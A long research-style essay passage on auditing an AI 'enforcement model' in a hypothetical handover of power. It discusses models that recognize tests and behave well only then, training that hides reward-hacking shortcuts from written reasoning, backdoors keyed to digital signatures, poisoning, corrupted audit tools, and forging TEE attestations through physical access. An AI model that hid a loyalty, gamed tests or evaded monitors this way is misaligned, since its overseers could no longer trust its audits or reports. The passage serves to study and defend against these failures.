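A model that can recognize a test can behave well until the test is over. Finnveden and colleagues argued that competent testers could usually prevent this. Testers at least as capable as the model could notice any clue that would give the test away, then remove it or design tests that leave the model unsure whether the situation is real. They would also understand when an action was harmful. To test a somewhat stronger model, they suggested combining many weaker but faster testers.

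They expected tools for reading a system's internals to strengthen these tests. Testers could use such tools to see why the system made a decision, and would be suspicious if it was trying to work out whether it was being tested. Testers might even be able to change its beliefs to convince it that the situation was real. They also estimated, very roughly, that a human-level AI could analyze all of its own weights at a cost within a factor of about 100 of its training cost. They thought that an institution willing to pay for transparency could more likely than not achieve a high degree of it eventually, though they were uncertain how readable future systems would be.

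That argument is weaker for a handover, because the project may have the most capable AI in the world and may have used it to build the enforcement model. Outside testers would then be less capable than the adversary and might overlook clues that the model can use.

Even capable testers can't generate some inputs. Finnveden and colleagues mention secret passwords and events that unfold over too long a time to be practical to simulate. Digital signatures would create the same problem in the hypothetical case. If the electoral commission signs the official result, testers without its private key can't give their simulated results a valid signature. An enforcement model that can check signatures could then behave perfectly in every test and recognize the real result when it arrived. Asking the commission to sign fictional results would solve this but create convincing forgeries.

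A safer solution is to have ordinary code check the signature, remove it and pass the result on in the format used in the tests. That code could also replace written reports with a form that lists vote totals, names and the dates members took the oath. This would leave the project fewer places to put a trigger phrase. The project might still use a particular vote total as a trigger if it could influence the count, and a form may omit context the model needs for a fair judgment.

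Models that recognize tests are already a practical concern. The loyal models that Lamerton and Roger built were meant to act only if the conversation seemed real. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on models that recognize evaluations or deliberately underperform in them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so auditors could search it for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but training can remove the remarks without removing the behavior.

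Google found an example of this in a small training run that it did not use for any product. The training had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. In some of its solutions, the model took shortcuts that earned a good score without doing the task properly. According to figures from Google's report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of the shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout the training.

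A project could apply such pressure deliberately by penalizing the model whenever it mentions the project's interests. The enforcement model might then favor the project while writing reasons that mention only recounts and oaths. Auditors should check the training record for any reward or penalty that depended on the written reasoning. If they find one, or if there is no record, clean reasoning is little evidence that the model is loyal to the terms. Some models may also be able to control what they write without such training. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, but nobody had measured the ability at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

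### Auditing tools from outside the project

AI systems now do much of the work in these audits, including writing the scenarios, playing the users, questioning the model and judging the transcripts. If the project supplies any of these systems, it can corrupt the audit without altering the enforcement model. The auditors would see a clean result if the system writing the scenarios avoided the circumstances that activate the loyalty, the one questioning the model dropped a promising lead, or the one judging the transcripts rated a biased verdict as reasonable.

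Even tools that haven't been compromised can also fail where they matter most. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the AI judge failed to return a verdict on 271 of about 34,000 conversation turns, even after several attempts. Content moderation caused these failures, 83% of which were in conversations designed to activate the loyalty. People should read the affected conversations themselves, because auditors who counted missing verdicts as clean would discard some of the strongest evidence.

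As with code review, auditors should use tools from several developers with no connection to the project. They can test each tool on transcripts in which they have planted favoritism. Some of these transcripts should favor the project by name, because a corrupted tool might flag favoritism toward anyone except the project. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the tools passed. If 2% of those contained favoritism, a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such transcript, though the readers would still have to recognize the favoritism.

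If the project is far ahead, its own model may be the best investigator available, and independent tools may miss things that it would find. The auditors can still use the project's model to suggest leads, because they can check each lead themselves. They should give no weight to its report that it found nothing.

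## What mathematics says about backdoors in trained models

An audit that finds no backdoor may have missed one that better tools would find, but cryptographers have proved that no practical test can detect some backdoors. Other theorems describe when a defender can recognize a trigger, reconstruct it, or remove a backdoor without finding it. All these results rest on assumptions, and a controlling project may be able to make some of them false.

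### What "undetectable" means

Cryptographers define an undetectable backdoor with a game. A referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee trains a model honestly. On tails, the referee uses a different procedure, which produces a model with a backdoor and a secret key that activates it. An auditor receives the model, runs any tests that a computer can finish in a reasonable time, and guesses how the coin landed. The backdoor is undetectable if no auditor can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

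The auditor's computing time is "reasonable" if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length, such as its square or cube. For the auditor to do no "noticeably" better than blind guessing, its advantage must shrink faster than one divided by any such power as the key gets longer. The key's owner can therefore offset faster computers by adding a few digits to the key.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, defined two versions of a game in which an auditor tries to tell a backdoored model from an honest one. The auditor has black-box access to the model in one version and white-box access to its weights in the other. In both, the backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honest one, because the auditor can measure accuracy. Both also compare the model with the output of a particular honest procedure, so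 an auditor who finds a component in the weights that this procedure never produces has won the game.

### A trigger that nobody can guess

Suppose the enforcement model wrongly answers "wait" only if the evidence contains a message with a valid digital signature from the project. Checking for this trigger requires only the public key, so nobody can extract the private key from the model's weights.

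A 128-bit secret has 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible values. At a trillion guesses per second, trying them all would take about 10^19 years, nearly 800 million times the age of the universe. Signature keys are often longer because some attacks are faster than guessing, and designers choose a length at which the best known attack takes about this much work. Auditors who feed the model random or realistic election files have practically no chance of including a valid signature by accident.

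Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone can add a backdoor of this kind to any model, and that no efficient black-box test will detect it. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find a single input on which the altered model and the original give different answers, even if they can read the altered model's weights. Seeing old triggers doesn't help anyone make a new one, so blocking each trigger after its use would not disable the backdoor, and in a handover the project may need to use it only once.

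The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse, and multiplying two large prime numbers appears to be one. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but digital signatures depend on them too. If they don't exist, auditors would lose the signatures that protect the rest of the handover mechanism.

White-box access still helps against this backdoor, because the construction doesn't hide the part of the network that checks signatures. An auditor who found an unexplained signature checker could reject the model without activating the backdoor. Auditors who can only send queries can't rule out such a backdoor, however many queries they send.

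### Backdoors that survive full access

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a white-box result, but for a much narrower group of models. In random-feature learning, a network passes its input through a layer of randomly chosen calculations, and training adjusts only what comes after. For two methods of this type, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even given the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the source of the random numbers.

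One of these proofs assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. New encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rest on similar assumptions. The other assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern planted in random data, a problem called sparse principal component analysis. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change that activates either of these backdoors can activate that backdoor on other inputs, a weakness the signature version lacks.

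Later work extended the white-box result. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proved that it holds for any training method if the developer then obfuscates the network, scrambling its workings without changing its answers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covered some networks with many layers, in which backdoors can evade even an auditor with unlimited computing power.

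| Result | What the auditor has | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, black-box | Answers to queries | All | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, white-box | Weights, training data and random numbers | Two random-feature methods with one hidden layer | Lattice problems or sparse principal component analysis are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights and architecture | Obfuscated networks | One-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist |
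| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | Lattice problems are hard, which stops outsiders from exploiting the backdoor |

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor that makes a network almost insensitive to a particular change in its input. In a handover, the project could alter an election file in that way and the model would treat it as almost the same file. The researchers tested single-layer networks against four search methods. One method, tried on small networks, found the planted pair of inputs only when the backdoor was extremely strong. The best pair found by the other three had outputs hundreds of millions of times further apart than the planted pair's. The researchers' guarantee against an auditor with unlimited computing power doesn't cover backdoors that strong. They think it plausible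 that no efficient test would detect them, but have not proved it.

None of the white-box results covers an ordinary large language model. The 2026 proof applies only to networks whose first layer stays random and untrained and whose later layers don't compress the information they receive. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the limit on compression would usually rule out a network that sorts images into ten categories, so it would also rule out most networks that reduce an election file to "transfer" or "wait". They also call the obfuscation that Kalavasis and colleagues rely on far from practical. In that result, honest models are obfuscated too, so the parties can avoid the problem by refusing any obfuscated enforcement model.

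Reading a language model's weights is still worthwhile, though it may not reveal a backdoor. Researchers have built cryptographic calculations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, aiming for a trigger that nobody could find even with the weights. This is a weaker property than undetectability, since an auditor might still notice something unusual in the weights.

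### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

Auditors might not need to decide whether a model has a backdoor if a monitor could recognize the trigger when someone used it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this with another game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and the range of inputs it will normally receive.
2. The referee picks one of those inputs at random to be the trigger.
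3. The attacker makes a second model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the honest model on almost everything else.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can usually tell whether a given input is the trigger, provided the backdoor changes the model's answers on few enough inputs. The defender trains fresh models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs. Those inputs are unlikely to include the trigger, so the fresh models learn the normal behavior. If most of them disagree with the suspect model about the given input, that input is probably the trigger. The method tolerates fewer altered inputs when the models are more flexible, because a more flexible model takes more examples to copy.

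The calculation can take impossibly long. Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast defense exists for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But under the same assumptions as Kalavasis and colleagues, no fast defense for general programs of moderate size can do better than random guessing. Neural networks can imitate such programs, so no fast defense can work for all neural networks.

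Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree processes an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, where each answer determines the next. The defender only has to count the questions used for the suspicious input. If all combinations of answers are equally likely, an exception that affects one input in a billion has to come after about 30 questions. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million would go through that many questions, so one that does is suspicious. Real election files are not uniformly random, which weakens this guarantee.

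The assumption that the trigger is chosen at random is the hardest one to satisfy in a handover. Christiano and colleagues included it because an attacker who could choose the trigger could easily hide the backdoor. A controlling project can choose its own trigger and design the enforcement model around it from the start. The researchers suggest that access to the whole training process might help a defender. In their proof that general programs can't be defended, a defender who had the secret used to build the altered program could easily find the trigger.

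### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might clean a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

For example, suppose a calculator adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, keeps only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of problems. To find 23 + 45, the defender picks a random number, say 30, asks for 23 + 30 and 45 − 30, and gets 53 and 15. The defender then asks for 53 + 15 and gets 68. This avoids any error planted for 23 + 45. Any of the three answers could still be wrong, so the defender repeats the procedure with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

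This works because the structure of addition lets the defender replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for tasks whose correct answers roughly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve. Their only assumption about the suspect model is that it is accurate on average, which the defender can test. Their proofs also assume that an attacker can't control the correct answers and that inputs are spread evenly over the possible range.

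In the method's basic version for linear formulas, small errors can grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables. For tasks whose answers have no pattern, removing a backdoor takes at least as much computation as training a new model, because the suspect model's answer to one question gives no information about the next. Nobody has shown that deciding whether a council has legitimately taken office has the structure these proofs need. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work on real models.

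A simpler defense makes many slightly different copies of an input and averages the model's answers to them. The 2022 paper proved that this can neutralize a backdoor if the trigger changes the input by a small enough amount and the task meets certain conditions. A project that knew how much the defender altered each input could get around the defense with a trigger that makes a larger change.

### Poisoned labels also teach the defender

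Many of these proofs let the attacker write the model directly or tamper with its random numbers. An attacker who can only add poisoned training examples has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker with a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The argument goes as follows:

1. The attacker uses the rule to label examples, pairing each trigger with the malicious response and everything else with a normal one.
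2. Training on these examples produces a model that responds maliciously to new triggers and normally to other inputs.
3. The model can now tell triggers from other inputs, so the training procedure has learned the rule from the labels.
4. A defender with equally many labeled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and learn the rule about as well.
5. If a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either.

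A signature-based rule is meant to be too hard to learn from examples, so an attacker can't install one by poisoning labels alone. Keeping a key secret doesn't change this. If the model receives the key as part of its input, a defender with full access can read it. If the key affects the weights only through the labels, the defender can learn from the same kind of labels.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. To recognize a trigger under a hard rule, the model would have to multiply each number by a different secret number, add the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. Kaneko also tried three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure,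 a writing style and a statistical pattern of words.

The attacker trained a model to respond maliciously to triggers. The defender trained another copy of the same base model to detect the triggers. The table shows how accurately each model separated new triggers from other inputs when the attacker used 10,000 poisoned triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
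|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret calculation on all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on the examples they had trained on but did no better than chance on new ones, because they had memorized the examples without learning the rule. A list of 16 numbers is too short for cryptographic security, so this experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning failed to learn the rule. Support for the claim about all efficient training procedures comes from the proof.

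In another experiment, a trigger had to contain all of the attacker's secret phrases, which numbered from one to ten. The attacker and the defender needed similar numbers of examples to reach 95% accuracy, though the defender sometimes needed up to about three times as many. Kaneko then withheld the labels from the attacker's rule, so the defender took likely triggers from an existing search tool and labeled them by watching how the backdoored model responded. This worked as well as the true labels for one or two phrases and took more examples for three to eight. With ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

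The defender's main problem is therefore getting examples of the trigger. Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples, which might come from adversarial testing or from investigating an earlier incident. If the project saves the backdoor for the day of the handover, there will be no earlier incident to investigate. If the project used poisoned labels, a complete training record contains the examples, but auditors still have to recognize them among the rest of the data.

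### What the controlling project can still do

Kaneko's result applies only if the trigger rule reaches the model through labels. It does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or plants through the random numbers used in training. It also does not cover training inputs that the attacker has chosen to carry information about a secret key, or models that consult an outside service to recognize the trigger. In the hypothetical case, a project that trained the enforcement model alone could have used any of these methods.

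The reassuring result is useful only if auditors have verified the training record. Re-running every training step exposes direct changes to the weights, and a jointly chosen random seed stops the project from planting a backdoor through the seed. But both checks would still pass if the project had used a secret key to choose the training inputs, because the record would be accurate. Outsiders therefore need to choose the inputs as well as check the labels. The base model needs the same precautions.

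Even with a perfect record, the theorem would not cover every secret loyalty, because Kaneko considers only a fixed response to inputs that satisfy a yes-or-no rule. A model that weighs the project's interests and generates a new excuse for each delay has no such rule for the auditors to reconstruct.

### Removal, retraining or a simpler model

If auditors can't rule out a backdoor in an enforcement model that the project has already trained, the easiest response is to fine-tune it a little more and hope that this destroys the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this can fail completely, because anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but that standard training doesn't change at all. Auditors who only queried the model might think they had removed the backdoor, though comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning would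 show no change.

Removal methods that are proven to work would be better, but no proof covers a language model that judges election reports. The parties could still use such methods as an extra precaution, for example by having independent tools rewrite each report in several ways and comparing the verdicts. People should investigate if the verdicts differ, but agreement wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because the trigger may have survived the rewriting.

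Training a new model under joint observation is more reliable because it can close the routes that Kaneko's theorem excludes, but it is expensive and slow. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that checking the computation is much harder when the trainer supplies expertise as well as computing power. If the project's engineers design the data and the training method, even a perfectly executed run could produce the model they want. Outside experts therefore have to make those choices, even if the resulting model is weaker.

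The parties may not need a language model. They could write the handover terms as a short decision tree that checks whether the electoral commission has certified the result, whether enough members have taken the oath, and whether a court has suspended the transfer. People could read every branch and prove the program correct, as they can with other small programs. A form with 30 yes-or-no boxes is too small to hold a 128-bit password that could trigger a backdoor, and it can be filled in only about 1.07 billion ways. A computer testing 1,000 forms per second could try them all in 12 days.

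The drawback is that the project could bribe or deceive whoever fills in the boxes. Several officials could answer each question independently, and a disagreement could stop the main system for everyone until the parties resolved it. This suits an election with a certified result and a public oath, but it works much less well for vague terms, such as a requirement that the council be "able to govern", because the officials would then be making the judgment meant for the enforcement model.

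The parties should therefore simplify the terms as far as they can before deciding how to train anything. If some questions still need a language model, they should train it jointly, use it only for those questions, and enter its answers in the same form. A backdoor could then corrupt a few boxes on the form, which the officials could check against the evidence, but it could not issue the verdict by itself.

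## Confirming remotely what is running

Whatever enforcement model the parties choose, their checks cover a particular set of files, and the project could run different ones. Remote attestation addresses this by having chips sign statements about the software they have loaded. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a chip meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading or altering what runs there. Cloud companies offer TEEs mainly so that customers can process private data on rented machines, while handover verifiers want them mainly for evidence of what is running.

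### Tracing one attestation

Suppose the 2,000 accelerators in the hypothetical data center are GPUs, the most common type, with eight in each server. Each of the 250 servers also has ordinary processors, which start the server, run the gate program and send work to the GPUs. The makers have built a secret key into every processor and GPU.

As a server starts up, it keeps a record of what it loads. Each stage hashes the next one before running it. A chip then hashes the old record together with the new hash and stores the result as the new record. Software can add to this record but can't erase anything from it without restarting the machine. A malicious program therefore can't remove its own entry, which the previous stage made before running it. The first stage is code that the maker fixed permanently in the chip.

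A verifier could then check one server as follows:

1. The verifier sends the server a new random number.
2. The server retrieves its startup record, which covers the firmware (low-level software that prepares the hardware), the operating system, the gate program and the software that runs the models.
3. Each GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings. Software in the processor's TEE checks the eight reports and adds the results to the record.
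4. The same software generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a report containing the record, the public key and the verifier's random number.
5. The verifier checks the signature. A certificate from the maker confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
6. The verifier compares the hashes with those in the public release log. Version 12 of the gate program, for example, should begin 9c41. The random number has to match too, or the report could be a recording of an earlier, honest one.
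7. Five key holders encrypt their parts of the key with the server's fresh public key. The software in the TEE decrypts the models' weights, hashes them and sends a second signed report, which the verifier compares with the approved hashes.

A server with unapproved software could forward the verifier's question to an approved server and pass off that server's answer as its own. The fresh key makes this useless, because only the approved server can read the key holders' reply. The lock chips would sign reports on themselves in the same way. Verifiers have to repeat the check on all 250 servers and treat any server that doesn't answer as unverified.

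Most of these parts exist. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100 GPU has keys fused in at manufacture, accepts only signed firmware at startup, and produces reports that a processor's TEE checks. The paper still concludes that using such features to enforce rules on advanced AI requires further research and development.

### What a valid attestation shows

If every check passes, the verifier knows that someone with a certified key responded to its request by signing a statement that a chip had loaded software with the approved hashes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the strength of this evidence depends on how well the TEE works, how current the list of approved hashes is and how far the verifier trusts the chipmaker. Verifiers also have to reject a firmware version as soon as someone finds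 a serious flaw in it.

An attestation can be valid even if the approved software contains a backdoor. Attestation of FTX's servers would have confirmed that they were running the approved code, including the exemption for flagged accounts. It might also have missed the database that listed those accounts. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Gloria Z (2026) considers incomplete attestation records perhaps the most likely failure. The post cites the security firm Trail of Bits, which audited WhatsApp's private AI service and stressed that the record has to include settings and startup options as well as programs. In the hypothetical case, a maintenance mode could be a startup option that the record leaves out.

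The record also describes what the server loaded, which may have changed since. An attacker who takes over the operating system after startup could alter programs that have already passed the check. If the processor hashes the weights before copying them to the GPUs, someone might swap them in between. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing the weights on the GPUs that will use them.

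Anything outside the TEE needs separate checks. Gloria Z gives the example of an AI assistant that runs in an attested TEE but sends its user's messages to an AI company's server, which the attestation doesn't cover. The enforcement model also receives its evidence about the election from outside, and even a perfect attestation wouldn't protect it from forged evidence.

The operator might also start a second, undeclared virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares the hardware) beside the attested one. The two are isolated from each other, so the attested machine would still produce a valid report. Gloria Z estimates that by diverting 1% of its computing power, a data center with 10,000 GPUs could reach the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty within about 100 days. The lock chips are supposed to block any undeclared virtual machine. Verifiers could also demand a calculation that uses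 the approved weights, with a deadline too short to load them first. A GPU holding something else in its memory would miss the deadline.

Large models run on several GPUs at once, so a customer also needs to verify how data moves between them. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested Nvidia's B300 system, in which switches carry this data. The customer could verify the processor, each GPU and the apparent health of the connections, but had to trust the machine's owner for the software that controls the switches and the tables that determine where data goes.

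### Systems already in use

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It ran on Apple's own chips and was designed so that even Apple couldn't see users' data. According to Apple (2026), a user's device sends private requests only to servers whose measurements appear in a public log. To run altered software for one person, Apple would therefore have to log that software where researchers could find it. Apple also publishes the source code of important components and a virtual environment in which anyone with a suitable Mac can run and inspect the software.

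A new server has to pass five checks, with several people taking part, before Apple issues its certificate. Apple's account of these controls doesn't cover the guards and locks that other firms provide at some of the data centers. That may be acceptable for a phone user, but it would be a serious omission in a handover. Apple also designs the chips, issues the certificates and writes most of the software. If a controlling project did all three, its verifiers would have to trust the party they were checking at every step. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would run some of this work on Google's cloud, in collaboration with Google and Nvidia. That would give more companies a chance to notice cheating, but Apple would have to rely on Google to protect the machines.

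Private Cloud Compute doesn't tell users how a model performed in an audit. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that does:

1. The auditor sends an encrypted test to a TEE, and the developer sends the encrypted model.
2. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score.
3. A public log stores the statement.
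4. When someone later uses the model, another TEE checks that its hash matches the logged one, and signs each answer.

The auditor can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. In a handover, this would let a rival government run secret election files on the enforcement model, then confirm that the same model was in charge on the day.

The researchers tested the method on the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using 500 questions from each of three standard tests. Their TEE had little memory and no GPU, so they had to compress the model. It answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. It also produced fewer than two tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while the GPU produced 202. At that speed a 300-token verdict takes almost three minutes, which is fast enough to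 decide once whether a council has taken office but too slow to screen every command. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the GPU, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $5.80 on a processor with the TEE, so going without a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22 and adding the TEE roughly doubled it again.

Newer GPUs can take part in a TEE themselves, with much less performance loss. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of about 1% to 3% when running models on well-configured B200 GPUs and 10% to 13% when training them. With standard software settings, the loss when running models could reach 30% to 40%. Yin and Wang found a loss of 13% to 27% on the B300, and in one test changing a single setting recovered more than half of it. All four researchers work for companies in this business, and neither paper tests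 whether the protection holds. Even the largest of these losses would matter little for a handover.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two of the largest AI services, let customers confirm that a model's answers came from a trusted execution environment (TEE), although both companies rent out machines with TEEs.

### The owner can forge the evidence

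In a handover, the party under suspicion owns the machines. In September and October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine could defeat attestation. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer who builds systems on TEEs, anyone with such access and about $1,000 of equipment could obtain a server's secret signing keys and use them to sign false reports. The researchers forged a report with nonsensical hashes, and it passed Intel's standard check at the highest level of trust. They also used a false report to join a blockchain's test network and received a secret meant only for approved machines.

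The findings apply to the latest TEEs from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers could also defeat attestation on Nvidia's GPUs, because it depends on the processor's TEE.

With one stolen key, the project could run any software on some of the servers and send the verifiers a report that listed 9c41 and every other approved hash. All the signatures would be valid. The report could also contain a public key that the project had made itself. The five key holders would then use that public key to encrypt their parts of the decryption key for the main system's weights, and the project could decrypt and copy the weights.

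Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attacks of this kind and that it would not list them in the public catalog of security flaws. It recommended a stronger setting on recent processors, which helps against one of the methods, and advised anyone relying on a machine to find out how well it is physically protected. Soon afterwards, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledged that a later method worked on recent processors too, but Intel did not change its position. According to the essay, AMD also considered such attacks out of scope and planned no fix, and software updates can't repair the weakness in processors already sold. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* reports that the company released updates that December for a different flaw that requires physical access, although it considered that flaw out of scope as well.

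The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the makers' defense in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that physical access is exactly what TEEs are supposed to guard against. The makers can reasonably reply that most customers rent from a cloud company that has guards and a reputation to lose. Handover verifiers can't rely on either, because the project employs the guards and may value control more than its reputation.

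Hardware has changed since then. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, covered in Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, combines 72 GPUs and 36 processors in one rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection between them and is the first system to extend a TEE across a whole rack. It might close some of the gaps that Yin and Wang found between GPUs. Intel (2026) describes a faster encrypted link between its processors and GPUs. But encrypting the connections doesn't by itself stop an owner from extracting a signing key. Verifiers should assume that the owner can still forge reports until independent researchers with full physical access have tried to forge them and failed.

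### Trusting the chipmaker

Even if nobody could extract a chip's key, verifiers would still depend on the chipmaker. A chipmaker that controls the master key behind its certificates could certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist, then use that key to sign any report. So could a thief who stole the master key, or a government that forced the company to cooperate.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so if the US government ran the project, a Chinese verifier would be relying on companies subject to the laws of the government it was checking. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. The essay suggests that such a letter could force a chipmaker to hand over the keys of individual processors, but acknowledges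 that this is speculative. A government determined to keep decisive AI power might also find other ways to pressure chipmakers.

Outsiders can check little of the makers' work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, found that most of the system's parts were closed, either inside the GPU or available only as machine code. Intel has published the source code of one central component of its TEE, but the code doesn't show whether the chip underneath contains a backdoor.

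Gloria Z calls this lack of hardware auditability the biggest problem with using TEEs to verify AI agreements. Gloria Z considers the known attacks numerous but fixable, because researchers can keep finding flaws and makers can correct them. But if nobody outside the company can examine a chip's design and manufacture, relying on attestation means trusting the chipmaker instead of the machine's operator. If an auditor is allowed into the factory, everyone else has to trust the auditor.

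According to the post, commercial demand for private AI will probably pay for much of the necessary work, and chips may become open, as encryption software did because rivals had to share it. The post also acknowledges that companies gain little from defending against a hostile state. In 2025 the chip makers declined to fix an attack that mattered little to their ordinary customers, which supports that doubt. The parties to a handover would probably have to pay for stronger chips themselves or physically inspect the existing ones.

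### Guards, seals and several makers

Guards who answer to the verifiers can make up for much of the weakness found in 2025. A forger needs physical access to the machine, so a locked room, cameras and tamper-evident seals on each server would make it hard to extract the keys unnoticed. These measures wouldn't help if the project had extracted the keys before the verifiers arrived, because those keys would still produce valid signatures.

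Intel has designed a way for a machine's operator to sign a statement that they control a particular processor. Resetting the processor gives it a new identity and invalidates old statements. In a handover, inspectors from several countries could watch the project reset each processor inside the guarded room, then sign the new identities themselves. The verifiers would reject any report without the inspectors' signature, including reports signed with keys stolen earlier. According to the essay on physical integrity, Intel had not yet released the tools for this. A group of companies called Proof of Cloud already uses human witnesses to confirm where particular machines are. This probably can't work on a large scale, according to the essay, but a single sealed building with 250 servers is manageable.

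Using chips from several makers also helps. The parties could run copies of the enforcement model on hardware from two or three makers, give each copy the same evidence, and stop the main system for everyone if the verdicts differed. One uncompromised machine would be enough to reveal a false verdict from another. Small rounding differences between chips would matter less here than in training, because the parties would compare only the answers "transfer" and "wait". But the researchers in 2025 broke the security of chips from more than one maker, so using several makers' chips can't replace the guards.

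| Weakness | Guards and seals | Chips from several makers |
|---|---|---|
| The owner extracts a signing key | Much harder, if the guards answer to the verifiers | Harder, because the owner has to defeat every type of chip |
| A maker or its government forges reports | Some help, if inspectors have listed every genuine machine | Helps if the makers are in different countries |
| One chip design contains a backdoor | Little help | Helps unless the other designs share the faulty part |
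| The startup record leaves out a setting | No help | No help |
| The approved software contains an override | No help | No help |

Using chips from more makers, however, makes secrecy harder to maintain, because each type of chip that can decrypt a model gives a thief another way to steal it. Schnabl and colleagues warn that a single broken TEE could leak both the model and the test. The parties should therefore spread the enforcement model across several makers' chips but keep the main system on as few types as possible. A leak of the enforcement model would help people search for inputs that fool it, but a leak of the main system would give the project a copy that no handover mechanism controls.

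## Inspecting the hardware lock

Guards and seals only start protecting the 2,000 lock chips in the hypothetical data center on the day inspectors install them. The project may have altered some of the chips before then to let unapproved software run.

### What the lock does

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes several ways to build such a lock from a guarantee processor, which enforces the rules, and an enclosure that protects it and the accelerator from tampering.

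In the strongest version, all data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor to reach the accelerator, so the processor can block them. It also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure and controls which other accelerators receive the key. A large model needs many accelerators working together, and an accelerator without a lock could not join the group.

The processor accepts new rules only if enough of the named parties have signed them. An owner who disliked a new rule might not install it, so the accelerator can also require a new license at regular intervals, and each license states the oldest set of rules it allows. If licenses last three months, the project can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Licenses would also help if the project openly refused to give up control in a handover, because the other parties could stop issuing them and the accelerators would shut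 down.

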